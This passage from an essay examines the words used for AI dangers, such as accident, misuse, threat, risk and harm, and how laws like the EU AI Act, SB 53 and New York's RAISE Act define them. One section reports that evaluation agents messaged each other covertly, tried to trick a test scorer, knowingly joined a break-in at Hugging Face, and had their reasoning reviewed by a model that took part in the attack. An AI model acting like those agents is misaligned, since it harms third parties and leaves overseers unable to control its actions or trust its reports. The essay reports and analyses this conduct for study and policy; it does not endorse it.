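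More than three-quarters of the respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can think that 50% is far too high an estimate of the chance of catastrophe but still consider a 2% chance far too large to ignore.

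## Accident, misuse or threat

Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may imagine very different ones. One may picture something like a factory explosion on a global scale, and the other something like an invasion. "Risk" covers both, so several writers have proposed names that make clear what kind of event to expect.

### Calling it an accident

In 2017, Sharkey distinguished the senses of "AI risk" because he wanted people to say "AI accidents" when they meant harm that nobody intended. He took his definition from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which describes accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. This definition covers a self-driving car that crashes because of its software, a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner, and a superintelligence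 that destroys humanity while pursuing a badly designed objective.

Sharkey thought the word "accident" would stop newcomers from imagining malicious robots, because an accident involves no malice. It would also put small and large failures on one scale. A listener could start with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, and move by believable steps to an accident involving superintelligence. Sceptics who worry only about small failures and people who fear extinction could agree that accidents need preventing, and argue only about how big they might get.

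He also thought the term "AI accidents" would make human extinction easier to raise in official meetings. A junior civil servant who brings up extinction may look foolish, but if a ministry is already discussing AI accidents, that includes very large ones unless somebody excludes them. He added that engineers talk about the risk that a bridge will collapse, not about "bridge risk".

One reader of Sharkey's post thought "AI accidents" gave no idea of the scale of a possible disaster, and suggested "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system" instead. Sharkey replied that this phrase would make people think of science fiction.

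Another reader thought the common ground might be an illusion. AI researchers would gladly support preventing accidents if they had self-driving cars in mind, but the speaker would then get "fewer funny looks" only by confusing two subjects. Funders could be misled in the same way. One commenter recalled that chemists relabelled their work to get nanotechnology money in the 2000s. Most of robotics could be relabelled as accident prevention, since robots bump into things all the time. Sharkey thought people were unlikely to confuse the two subjects. But *AI Accidents* (2021), a brief for policymakers by Arnold and Toner of Georgetown University, used the phrase for failures of fragile systems in places such as hospitals, power plants and financial markets, which could be terrible but would fall far short of extinction.

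Someone else asked whether "accident" would acquire the unwanted associations of "risk", since euphemisms often take on those of the words they replace. Critch remembered "AI safety" as a euphemism that became a problem, which suggests that this could happen.

One reader objected to the word "accident", pointing out that an accident interrupts a machine's normal operation. The superintelligence that MIRI fears would do its damage while working normally. Sharkey's definition covers this case, since a machine with a bad objective is badly designed. In everyday English, though, people would hesitate to use the word for damage that a machine did every day for a year.

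*Proposal*, a forum post from 2023, made the more modest suggestion of keeping "existential risk" and adding "accident risk" for listeners who assume the speaker is worried about misuse. In an imaginary conversation, Alice keeps assuming this, and Bob cannot find a comparison she recognizes. When he says "accident risk", she thinks of car crashes and industrial accidents and wants to know more. The author guessed that the new term would raise the chance of her looking into the subject from about 10% to 30%.

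The author also admired how society treats heavy machinery. A factory owner cannot use an expert's brilliant plan as a reason to skip safety checks, or the possibility that workers in China might lose limbs too. One person who replied thought the danger sounded more like war, because a powerful entity would choose to destroy humanity, whatever mistake had let it loose. Another pointed out that health and safety officers would call the AI a "hazard".

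### Accidents and blame

The AI researcher David Krueger dislikes "accident" for a different reason. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, he argued that the word excuses developers by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In his view, some of them almost certainly knew about the danger and did not take it seriously enough. "Misuse" suggests someone who set out to destroy the world, and hardly anyone wants to do that. Krueger expects the cause to be mild selfishness, since most people will accept some chance of catastrophe in exchange for a large personal benefit.

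Many of the replies were about whether the word "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, mentioned the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission on the "accident" there assigned plenty of blame in its report. On the other side, one commenter reported that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests that no one is at fault, and another reported that some car insurers prefer "collision".

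These examples show that an accident can be somebody's fault. Krueger is uneasy about the word "accident" because people often use it to ask for leniency. A child who says that breaking the vase was an accident hopes for a milder punishment, and a company might use the word for the same reason.

One commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that researchers who do not feel reckless at work would think the warning did not apply to them. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, more like breaking a plate than destroying the universe.

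Byrnes defended the distinction as a way to separate catastrophes that an AI's builders wanted from ones they did not. He wanted it because the people he talks to keep assuming he means deliberate killing, however often he denies it. Krueger clarified that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed with that objection. For example, two countries might each use an obedient AI to win a war, and humanity might die in the crossfire even though neither AI malfunctioned and neither country was necessarily a villain.

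### When nobody in particular is the cause

Krueger thinks that most of the danger is "structural", a term he took from earlier work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that people who talk about accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm. They see an engineer who should have been more careful, or a criminal who should not have had access to the technology. But sometimes the danger would be much the same even if that person had behaved better, because everybody is under the same pressure. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what triggered the slide.

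Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Historians disagree about whether this helped start and spread the war. If it did, railways contributed to millions of deaths even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also described an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a simple technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who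 was reportedly thinking of closing their division. Better engineers might have helped, as might a regulator that required every company to keep its emergency brakes on.

The same reasoning applies to Grace's games, in which each player builds a dangerous machine because the other will build one anyway. Telling one player to be more careful changes little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore recommended shared rules and institutions, and wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers.

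They offered the structural view as a supplement to talk of accidents and misuse. It cannot easily be a separate category, since the Uber crash, for example, was also an accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later explanation of the idea, notes that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Krueger's objection to "accident" also applies to "structural risk", which Shah said sounds to him as though the problem lay in the structure and no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but worried that people who heard only about careless developers would think more careful ones were the whole solution.

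### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Because security specialists require both capability and intent, they would not call a friendly country with nuclear missiles a threat, or an angry man who has no means of hurting anyone. Specialists in terrorism often put threat into a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here "threat" is the probability that somebody attacks, "vulnerability" is the probability that an attack succeeds, and "consequence" is the damage if it does. Suppose a railway station has a 0.2 chance of an attack this year, an attack would have a 0.5 chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. The risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 100 expected deaths. This is the ordinary formula for expected loss, with the probability of harm split into two parts.

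The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), when the United States was using methods based on it to decide which infrastructure to protect. One of his complaints was that the formula ignores connections between its parts. Suppose the station's vulnerability is 0.5 because a guard who would stop any attack works there every other night. Attackers who have watched the station will come when the guard is off. Every attack will then succeed, so the expected number of deaths is 200 instead of 100.

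A related problem arises when attackers can choose among several targets. Suppose a government has two stations, North and South, each with 1,000 people. Its analysts put the chance of an attack at 0.2 for North and 0.05 for South, and any attack has a 0.5 chance of succeeding. Sending all of its new guards to North would cut an attack's chance of success there to 0.1, while dividing them would cut it to 0.3 at both stations.

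| Expected deaths | No new guards | All new guards at North | Guards divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the chances of attack stay the same | 125 | 45 | 75 |
| If attackers choose the weaker station | 125 | 125 | 75 |

An analyst who relies on the formula and treats the chances of attack as fixed will send all the guards to North. The attackers will notice and attack South instead, and the government will have wasted its money. Cox recommended that defenders work out the attackers' best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that does best against that response. In this example, they should divide the guards.

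Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrasted attackers, who can respond to a risk assessment, with earthquakes and tornadoes, which cannot. They imagined experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders will be ready, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He picks the third, so the ranking has made the experts' prediction wrong.

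Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things that the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox gave the example of an attacker with two plans that could each kill a million people. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Preparing only for B saves 900,000 of the million if the attacker uses B, and preparing for both saves 800,000 under either plan. The attacker will choose B unless he can find out beforehand that it wouldn't work, in which case he will switch to A. If he can always find this out, he will switch 40% of the time. Preparing only for B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), and preparing for both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). Brown and Cox accept that preparing for B alone is correct when the attacker can't learn enough to change his mind.

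The risk analyst Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider what terrorists know if the analysts don't know it themselves. This problem would be much greater with a superintelligence, which would by definition know and understand more than the people guarding against it. Someone who estimated its danger as they would an earthquake's, by listing the ways it might escape and giving each a fixed probability, could be badly wrong even if every figure was reasonable at the time.

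### Whether an AI can have intent

Even if a threat needs intent, the term "AI threat" need not assume that machines have feelings. "Intent" can mean a wish to do harm for its own sake, which few people expect of an AI, but it can also mean choosing an action for some other purpose and accepting the harm it causes. A burglar who breaks a window to steal jewellery has no interest in the broken glass, but the householder still regards him as a threat. The superintelligence that Tegmark describes, which kills people as a side effect, would be more like the burglar than a sadist.

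Cox's criticism applies to anything that finds out where the guards are and goes somewhere else, whatever it feels. Adapting to a defence is not enough for intent, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without intending to. A chess program comes closer because it considers an opponent's possible replies before it moves. An AI that pursued a goal in this way, and planned around the people trying to stop it, would have all the intent that a security specialist needs to consider, whether or not it could also deserve blame.

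*Reframing the AI Risk* recommends describing AI as software without any will of its own, because talk of superhuman agents makes respectable people stop listening, whereas most people would agree that it is mad to let an unchecked program run a power station. One reader warned that researchers would see through this and accuse people worried about AI of using euphemisms. Another called the comparison with software bugs "dangerously misleading", because it implies that developers know what they want an AI to do and need only program it more carefully.

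The people in Field's survey who saw AI as a controllable tool would probably find "accident" natural, and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent might prefer "threat". Using either word therefore means taking a side in their dispute, while using "risk" does not.

"Threat" in the strict sense is also premature, because no superintelligence exists yet and so none has the capability to do harm. The companies trying to build one do exist, but they don't intend to kill anybody. Superintelligence is something that could become a threat in this sense, although in ordinary speech people can call any serious danger a threat.

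### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, and took no payment from OpenAI.

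Many of the agents had tasks with no permitted solution. Their main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make, so the attack did not improve their scores.

People described the event differently as they learned more about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an "intrusion" by an autonomous AI system that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whose agents they were. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*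 referred to unknown "attackers" who had used an AI model, which would have made it a case of misuse. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had been involved in a "security incident during model evaluation". The programmer Simon Willison called it an "accidental attack" in the title of *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

"Misuse" turned out to be the wrong word for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had asked the models to attack software in a test, but the published reports do not mention anyone telling them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". "Hazard" still fits a model that might do the same again, but it is too weak for an event that has already done damage. For this reason, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a database of AI failures,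 classes the attack as an incident.

"Accident" describes OpenAI's part fairly well, since the company did not want its agents to do this. But there had been earlier signs of trouble. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company believes the system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. If this was an accident, it was one that people can be blamed for, like the one at Three Mile Island.

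The agents' behaviour was not accidental, because they worked on the attack for days and divided the labour among themselves. In late July, Fortune (2026) said that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The August reports support the employee's statement but contradict Fortune's claim. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents joined because they thought it would help with cheating and because they tended to help one another. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part.

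The agents were a threat to Hugging Face by the same standard as the burglar. They could break in, they meant to, and when one approach failed they tried another. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot. A reader of the essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. This is probably right, but it explains where the agents' intent came from and does not show that they had none.

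The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from reasoning they wrote down as they worked. There was far too much of it for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to go through it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

Nobody has yet shown that the cause was structural. In the Uber case, investigators found that engineers had switched off the brake because of competition. But OpenAI says it reduced its safeguards to measure what the models could do. Commercial pressure may have contributed to the missed warnings, but the investigators in the OpenAI case had agreed with the company not to examine its safeguards or how the agents came to behave this way.

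Willison's "accidental attack" fits better than "accident", "misuse" or "threat" alone, because OpenAI's agents intended the attack but OpenAI did not. The phrase would also suit the catastrophe that MIRI describes, in which people build a superintelligence meaning no harm and it then deliberately works against them. Whether people want to call that prospect an accident or a threat depends on whether they are thinking of the builders or the machine.

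## Risk or harm, and what the choice does in law

The break-in at Hugging Face was more than a risk, because it had already happened. Some critics of the phrase "AI risk" say the same about much of what AI does now. They object that "risk" draws attention to a catastrophe that may never come and away from people AI has already injured. Legislators in America and Europe have written "risk" into their laws, where the choice between "risk" and "harm" can affect what a company must do and whether an injured person can sue.

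### People already harmed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark helped to found, published a letter asking for a pause in AI development. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". The paper's authors criticised the letter in a statement published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), a research institute that one of them, Timnit Gebru, founded. They said the letter dwelt on "hypothetical risks" and ignored "actual harms", and they blamed longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the distant future.

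The statement describes three kinds of harm. Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build their products. Synthetic text and images spread prejudice and make it harder to know what to believe. A few people are gaining a great deal of power. The authors wanted those most affected to have a say, including artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatized by filtering what AI systems produce. They also noticed that a footnote in the letter gave eugenics as an example of something "potentially catastrophic", although it has already ruined many lives.

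They also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" may lead people to blame the machine. They insisted that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". The word "harm" helps here because people who hear that someone has been harmed are likely to ask who did it, whereas they can discuss a risk at length without asking who is responsible.

Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, put the objection more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

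This objection is strong against a letter that leaves injured people out, but weaker against the word "risk", which people also use for present problems. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial took the critics' side, under a headline calling for an end to talk of doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) also uses "risks" for everything from present injuries to much wider dangers. The critics are objecting to the narrow sense of "AI risk" that Sharkey identified, in which the phrase refers only to a catastrophe. Adding "existential" or "extinction" makes the meaning clearer but does not answer their objection.

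### Whether attention to one takes it from the other

Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, made a fuller case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that researchers and funders also have to set priorities. If extinction becomes a global priority, they expect surveillance, biased software and the effects of AI on workers to get less attention. They point out that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids, because an impact is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

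Their best example is the release of AI models. People who fear that an AI could escape human control may want to stop companies from publishing their models for anyone to download, while people who fear monopolies, or want outsiders to be able to inspect the models, may want companies to publish more. A legislator cannot fully satisfy both groups.

Richards and colleagues also claim that work on extinction can get in the way of work on known harms, but that work on known harms does not get in the way of preventing extinction. This is hard to accept if attention is as limited as they say, since an official who spends a year on hiring software can't spend that year on superintelligence. They need to add that solving present problems also helps with future ones, which is only sometimes true. People who learn to resist AI-assisted fraud may be slightly harder for a superintelligence to manipulate,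 but better hiring software would do little to keep a superintelligence under control.

The philosopher Huw Price once directed a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replied to the *Nature* editorial with a safety rule that he thinks even well-qualified people often overlook: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be false alarms, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is a much worse mistake.

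Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the true figure was about one in 100. For AI, with eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests looking at airlines instead. They have about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every ten million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable chance of extinction.

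The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, which is 38,000 times one in ten million. The comparison is rough, because a flight lasts a few hours and the forecast covered most of a century. But even people who think extinction very unlikely usually put its probability far above Price's limit.

Price's rule covers when a danger deserves attention, but not how much money to spend on it or what freedoms to restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor demanded strong evidence to justify restrictions. Someone can consistently require less evidence to investigate a danger than to ban things because of it. Price thinks people should care about present and future dangers together, since the same regulators will have to deal with both.

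Whether talk of extinction has distracted anyone is an empirical question. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the objection into four claims: that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to make laws about the future. They found little support for any of them. They think ChatGPT better explains the rise in investment, and they observe that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, gained influence by playing dangers down. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophes.

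Newsom has since signed a law on catastrophes too, which weakens the last example but does not save the objection. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state laws and bills on AI are still about bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. Legislators seem able to work on more than one problem. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudiced material from training data may help people now but do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group had an interest in the answer, although readers can check its examples. These examples don't show what happens to public concern, which other researchers have studied by experiment.

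Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer more recent support for the critics. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered the power of large companies or the equipment that AI depends on. They want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people actually build and use AI. The review included only papers in two academic databases, so it left out the books and online essays in which people such as Yudkowsky and Soares make their case. It is better evidence about the quality of the academic papers than about the size of the danger.

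### What comes with the word "risk"

"Stochastic Parrots" warned that talk of risk would make people forget present harms. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2023) noticed that legislators do remember present harms, such as discrimination by hiring software, but treat them as risks. She thinks this has consequences that few legislators have considered.

In American courts, the distinction between risk and harm can decide who may claim damages. Kaminski cites *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a credit agency that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The agency had sent the reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The court let those 1,853 people claim damages over the reports but not the other 6,332, because a mere risk of future harm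 was not enough.

Kaminski uses "risk regulation" to mean rules that try to prevent or reduce harm across a whole population, usually before it happens. She contrasts this with liability, under which an injured person sues whoever was responsible. She thinks a legislator who chooses risk regulation also takes on its "policy baggage", the habits and problems it brings from fields such as pollution control.

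Kaminski distinguishes danger, which people avoid, from risk, which they accept for the sake of a benefit. Regulators who think in terms of risk therefore tend to ask how to make a technology safe enough to use, and seldom ask whether anyone should use it. Her example is NarxCare, a program that gives American doctors a score for how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. A patient in pain can miss out on the right treatment because of a wrong score. Some fear that the program gives women worse scores, and Kaminski quotes another scholar who found no scientific evidence that such monitoring programs reduce overdose deaths. Even so, critics mostly ask for better scores, and hardly anyone proposes abolishing the programs.

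**Measurement.** A regulator can set a limit for a poison in drinking water and test the water for it. Fairness is much harder to test. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men but only 30 of the women have the experience the employer wants. A program that picks everyone with the experience will choose twice as many men as women. A program that picks 45 of each must turn down 15 experienced men and accept 15 women without the experience. An engineer can measure how closely a program follows either rule, but no measurement will show which rule is fair.

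Kaminski sees two dangers in this. One is that regulators will ignore what they cannot measure. She cites a complaint that America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks on power plants because it could not quantify them. The other is that somebody will present a political choice as a technical one. When American regulators used animal tests to decide how much of a substance people could safely eat, they allowed for the difference between animals and people with a factor of 100, based more on intuition than on science. The European Union's draft AI Act left much of the technical detail to private standards bodies, and Kaminski feared that these bodies would end up deciding what counts as fair.

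**Redress.** Risk regulators consider whole populations, so they may accept a rule that helps most people even if it badly hurts a few. Those few often get nothing, because many systems of risk regulation have no way to compensate anyone. Sometimes the regulation also prevents them from suing. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, another of Kaminski's cases, a catheter burst in a man's artery during heart surgery. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that he could not sue the maker under state law, because a federal regulator had approved the device. Regulators also learn from lawsuits which products are failing. Kaminski argues that without lawsuits, the rules may go out of date, or regulated companies may gain too much influence over any revision.

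These three criticisms do not apply equally to the danger from advanced AI. The first applies fully, because people disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. The second resembles the dispute about p(doom), in which the figures can make a guess look like a measurement. The third hardly applies to extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages, so only rules that work beforehand are useful. Kaminski accepts that risk regulation is arguably well suited to preventing catastrophes, though she doubts that anyone can foresee all of them.

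She also doesn't show that the word "risk" causes these problems. She compared laws and proposals, but a legislator who already wants companies to keep using AI may choose the language of risk because it suits that aim.

### The case for regulating risks

Kaminski sets out the arguments for risk regulation fairly, having made some of them herself. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short introduction to her article, mentions that AI tends to harm many people at once and that an injured person may struggle to prove what caused the injury. If a program rejects a woman for a job, she may never learn that a program was involved. If she does find out, she will need an expert to explain how it works, which may cost more than she could win. A regulator who tests the program before employers use it can protect thousands of applicants who would never have sued.

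Kolt (2024) gives two further reasons. AI companies are under pressure to overtake one another, and they are unlikely to bear the full cost of the harm they cause. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a system with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the expected loss to the company is only $100 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. If a safety measure costing $1 billion would remove the danger, society should want it. The threat of a lawsuit would not make the company pay for the measure, but a legal duty to take it would.

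Legislators can also fix some of the faults Kaminski describes. American nuclear plants need a licence, and their operators must carry insurance to compensate people after an accident. Risk regulation could include a similar rule for AI. It also does not always assume that people will adopt a technology. Kaminski's own examples include the Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law that banned any food additive found to cause cancer, however small the risk.

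### What the legal terms require

Laws that use the word "risk" can differ greatly, and Kaminski traces several kinds to different origins. Under an American environmental law, officials must publish an assessment before a project begins so that the public can argue about it. British officials developed a method of scoring each company's risk and sending more inspectors to those with high scores. Large companies have their own methods of risk management, which they mostly keep private. When a law requires a "risk assessment", a campaigner may therefore expect a public document, while the company expects to keep the assessment to itself.

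The EU's AI Act descends from the British method. Its definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers both the probability and the severity of a harm. This is close to the usual technical sense, but legislators did not say how to combine the two. In practice they sorted uses of AI into levels. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, lists spam filters and computer games among the many uses with few rules or none. Software for choosing job applicants is in the high-risk group, where providers must meet much stricter requirements. The Act prohibits uses in the top level, such as some ways of manipulating people's behaviour. Kaminski thought the requirements in the draft changed too sharply between levels, since the providers of two similar programs could have very different duties.

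Harm in this law includes damage to people's fundamental rights, so European "risk" covers much of the harm that "Stochastic Parrots" describes. The same article uses a separate term, "systemic risk", for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A company whose model is classed as having systemic risk must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these companies counts loss of control as a systemic risk, so this term comes closest to the danger from superintelligence.

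In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary risk management framework for AI in 2023. Its definition of risk also combines probability with the size of the consequences, but like ISO's, it includes good consequences as well as bad ones. Kaminski places the framework in the tradition of private risk management and notes that NIST left others to decide how much risk is too much. A company can therefore follow every step and still accept a 5% chance of disaster.

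California's SB 53 uses a much narrower term, "catastrophic risk." It means a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

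This definition leaves a lot out. Suppose criminals use cloned voices to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people. The victims lose $2 billion, twice the threshold, but the losses come from 100,000 separate frauds, so there was no catastrophic risk under this law. The Hugging Face break-in involved a cyberattack that no human directed, but nobody has reported deaths or damage near the required scale. "Foreseeable and material" could also exclude some very unlikely catastrophes. A company that puts the chance of extinction at one in a million might argue that the risk is not material, although it would still be well worth worrying about by Price's rule.

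New York's legislators chose a different noun when they passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, making "critical harm" its central term. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares the act's threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage with California's. The legislators still needed the word "risk" for the chance of such harm, because the law could apply before any harm happened. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a large developer could not release a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

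Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Legislators amended it in March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that developers must now explain how they handle "catastrophic risk" instead of "critical harm". The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

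| Law or framework | Term | What it covers | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk | Probability and severity of harm, including harm to rights | Anything from no duties to a ban, depending on the use |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Large-scale harm from the most capable general models | Testing, reduction of risks, security, incident reports |
| NIST framework | Risk | Probability and size of good or bad consequences | Voluntary steps |
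| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| New York, 2025 text | Critical harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion of damage | Safety plan, no release at "unreasonable risk" |
| New York, 2026 text | Catastrophic risk | Much as in California | Published safety plans, incident reports |

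The change of noun in New York probably mattered less than the change in duties. According to *The RAISE Act* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), the amended Act requires a large developer to publish its safety plan, update it every year and manage catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally. The developer must also publish a report before releasing a new model. California's law, which New York's now resembles, has no general ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk. Such a ban would restrict a company far more than a duty to publish a plan, whichever noun legislators used to define the disaster.

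The amendment also changed which companies have the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the test for a "large" developer used to depend on computing and now depends on revenue. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a large developer must have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A well-funded start-up with no customers could therefore train an extremely capable model without a large developer's duties.

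Legislators still needed a word for harm that has already happened, and they chose "incident". The Wiley alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives model theft that leads to death or injury as one example of a "critical safety incident". Under California's law, a developer normally has 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death. New York's 2025 text allowed 72 hours. The report goes to the government and may help prevent another incident, but, as Kaminski would point out, it does not compensate the victims.

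### Managing the danger or forbidding it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The sentence making this demand does not contain the word "risk".

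Two years earlier, Richards and colleagues had asked why people who took extinction seriously did not want to stop all AI research. They suspected that most researchers would reject a complete halt and so did not really believe in the danger. The 2025 statement is a partial answer, because its signatories were willing to stop one kind of research and expected to keep the benefits of the rest.

California's law lets a company go ahead while it is uncertain, provided it publishes its plan for managing risk and follows the other rules, whereas the proposed ban would stop everyone from going ahead until the doubt is gone. Kaminski calls the ban's approach precautionary. Risk regulation sometimes takes this approach too. In America, for example, nobody may sell a new medicine until its maker has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective.

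The European law uses the language of risk even for prohibitions. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as product safety legislation at heart, yet its top level consists of practices that legislators banned because the risk was "unacceptable". Superintelligence is not on the list, but legislators could use the same language to ban it.

The comparison with medicines fails on testing. A drug company can give a new medicine to a few volunteers before millions of people take it, but nobody can try out a superintelligence on a small part of humanity. It is therefore unclear what evidence would persuade scientists to lift the ban. Supporters can treat this as a reason to keep the ban in place, while opponents can object that a ban is permanent if no evidence could ever end it, whatever the intention.

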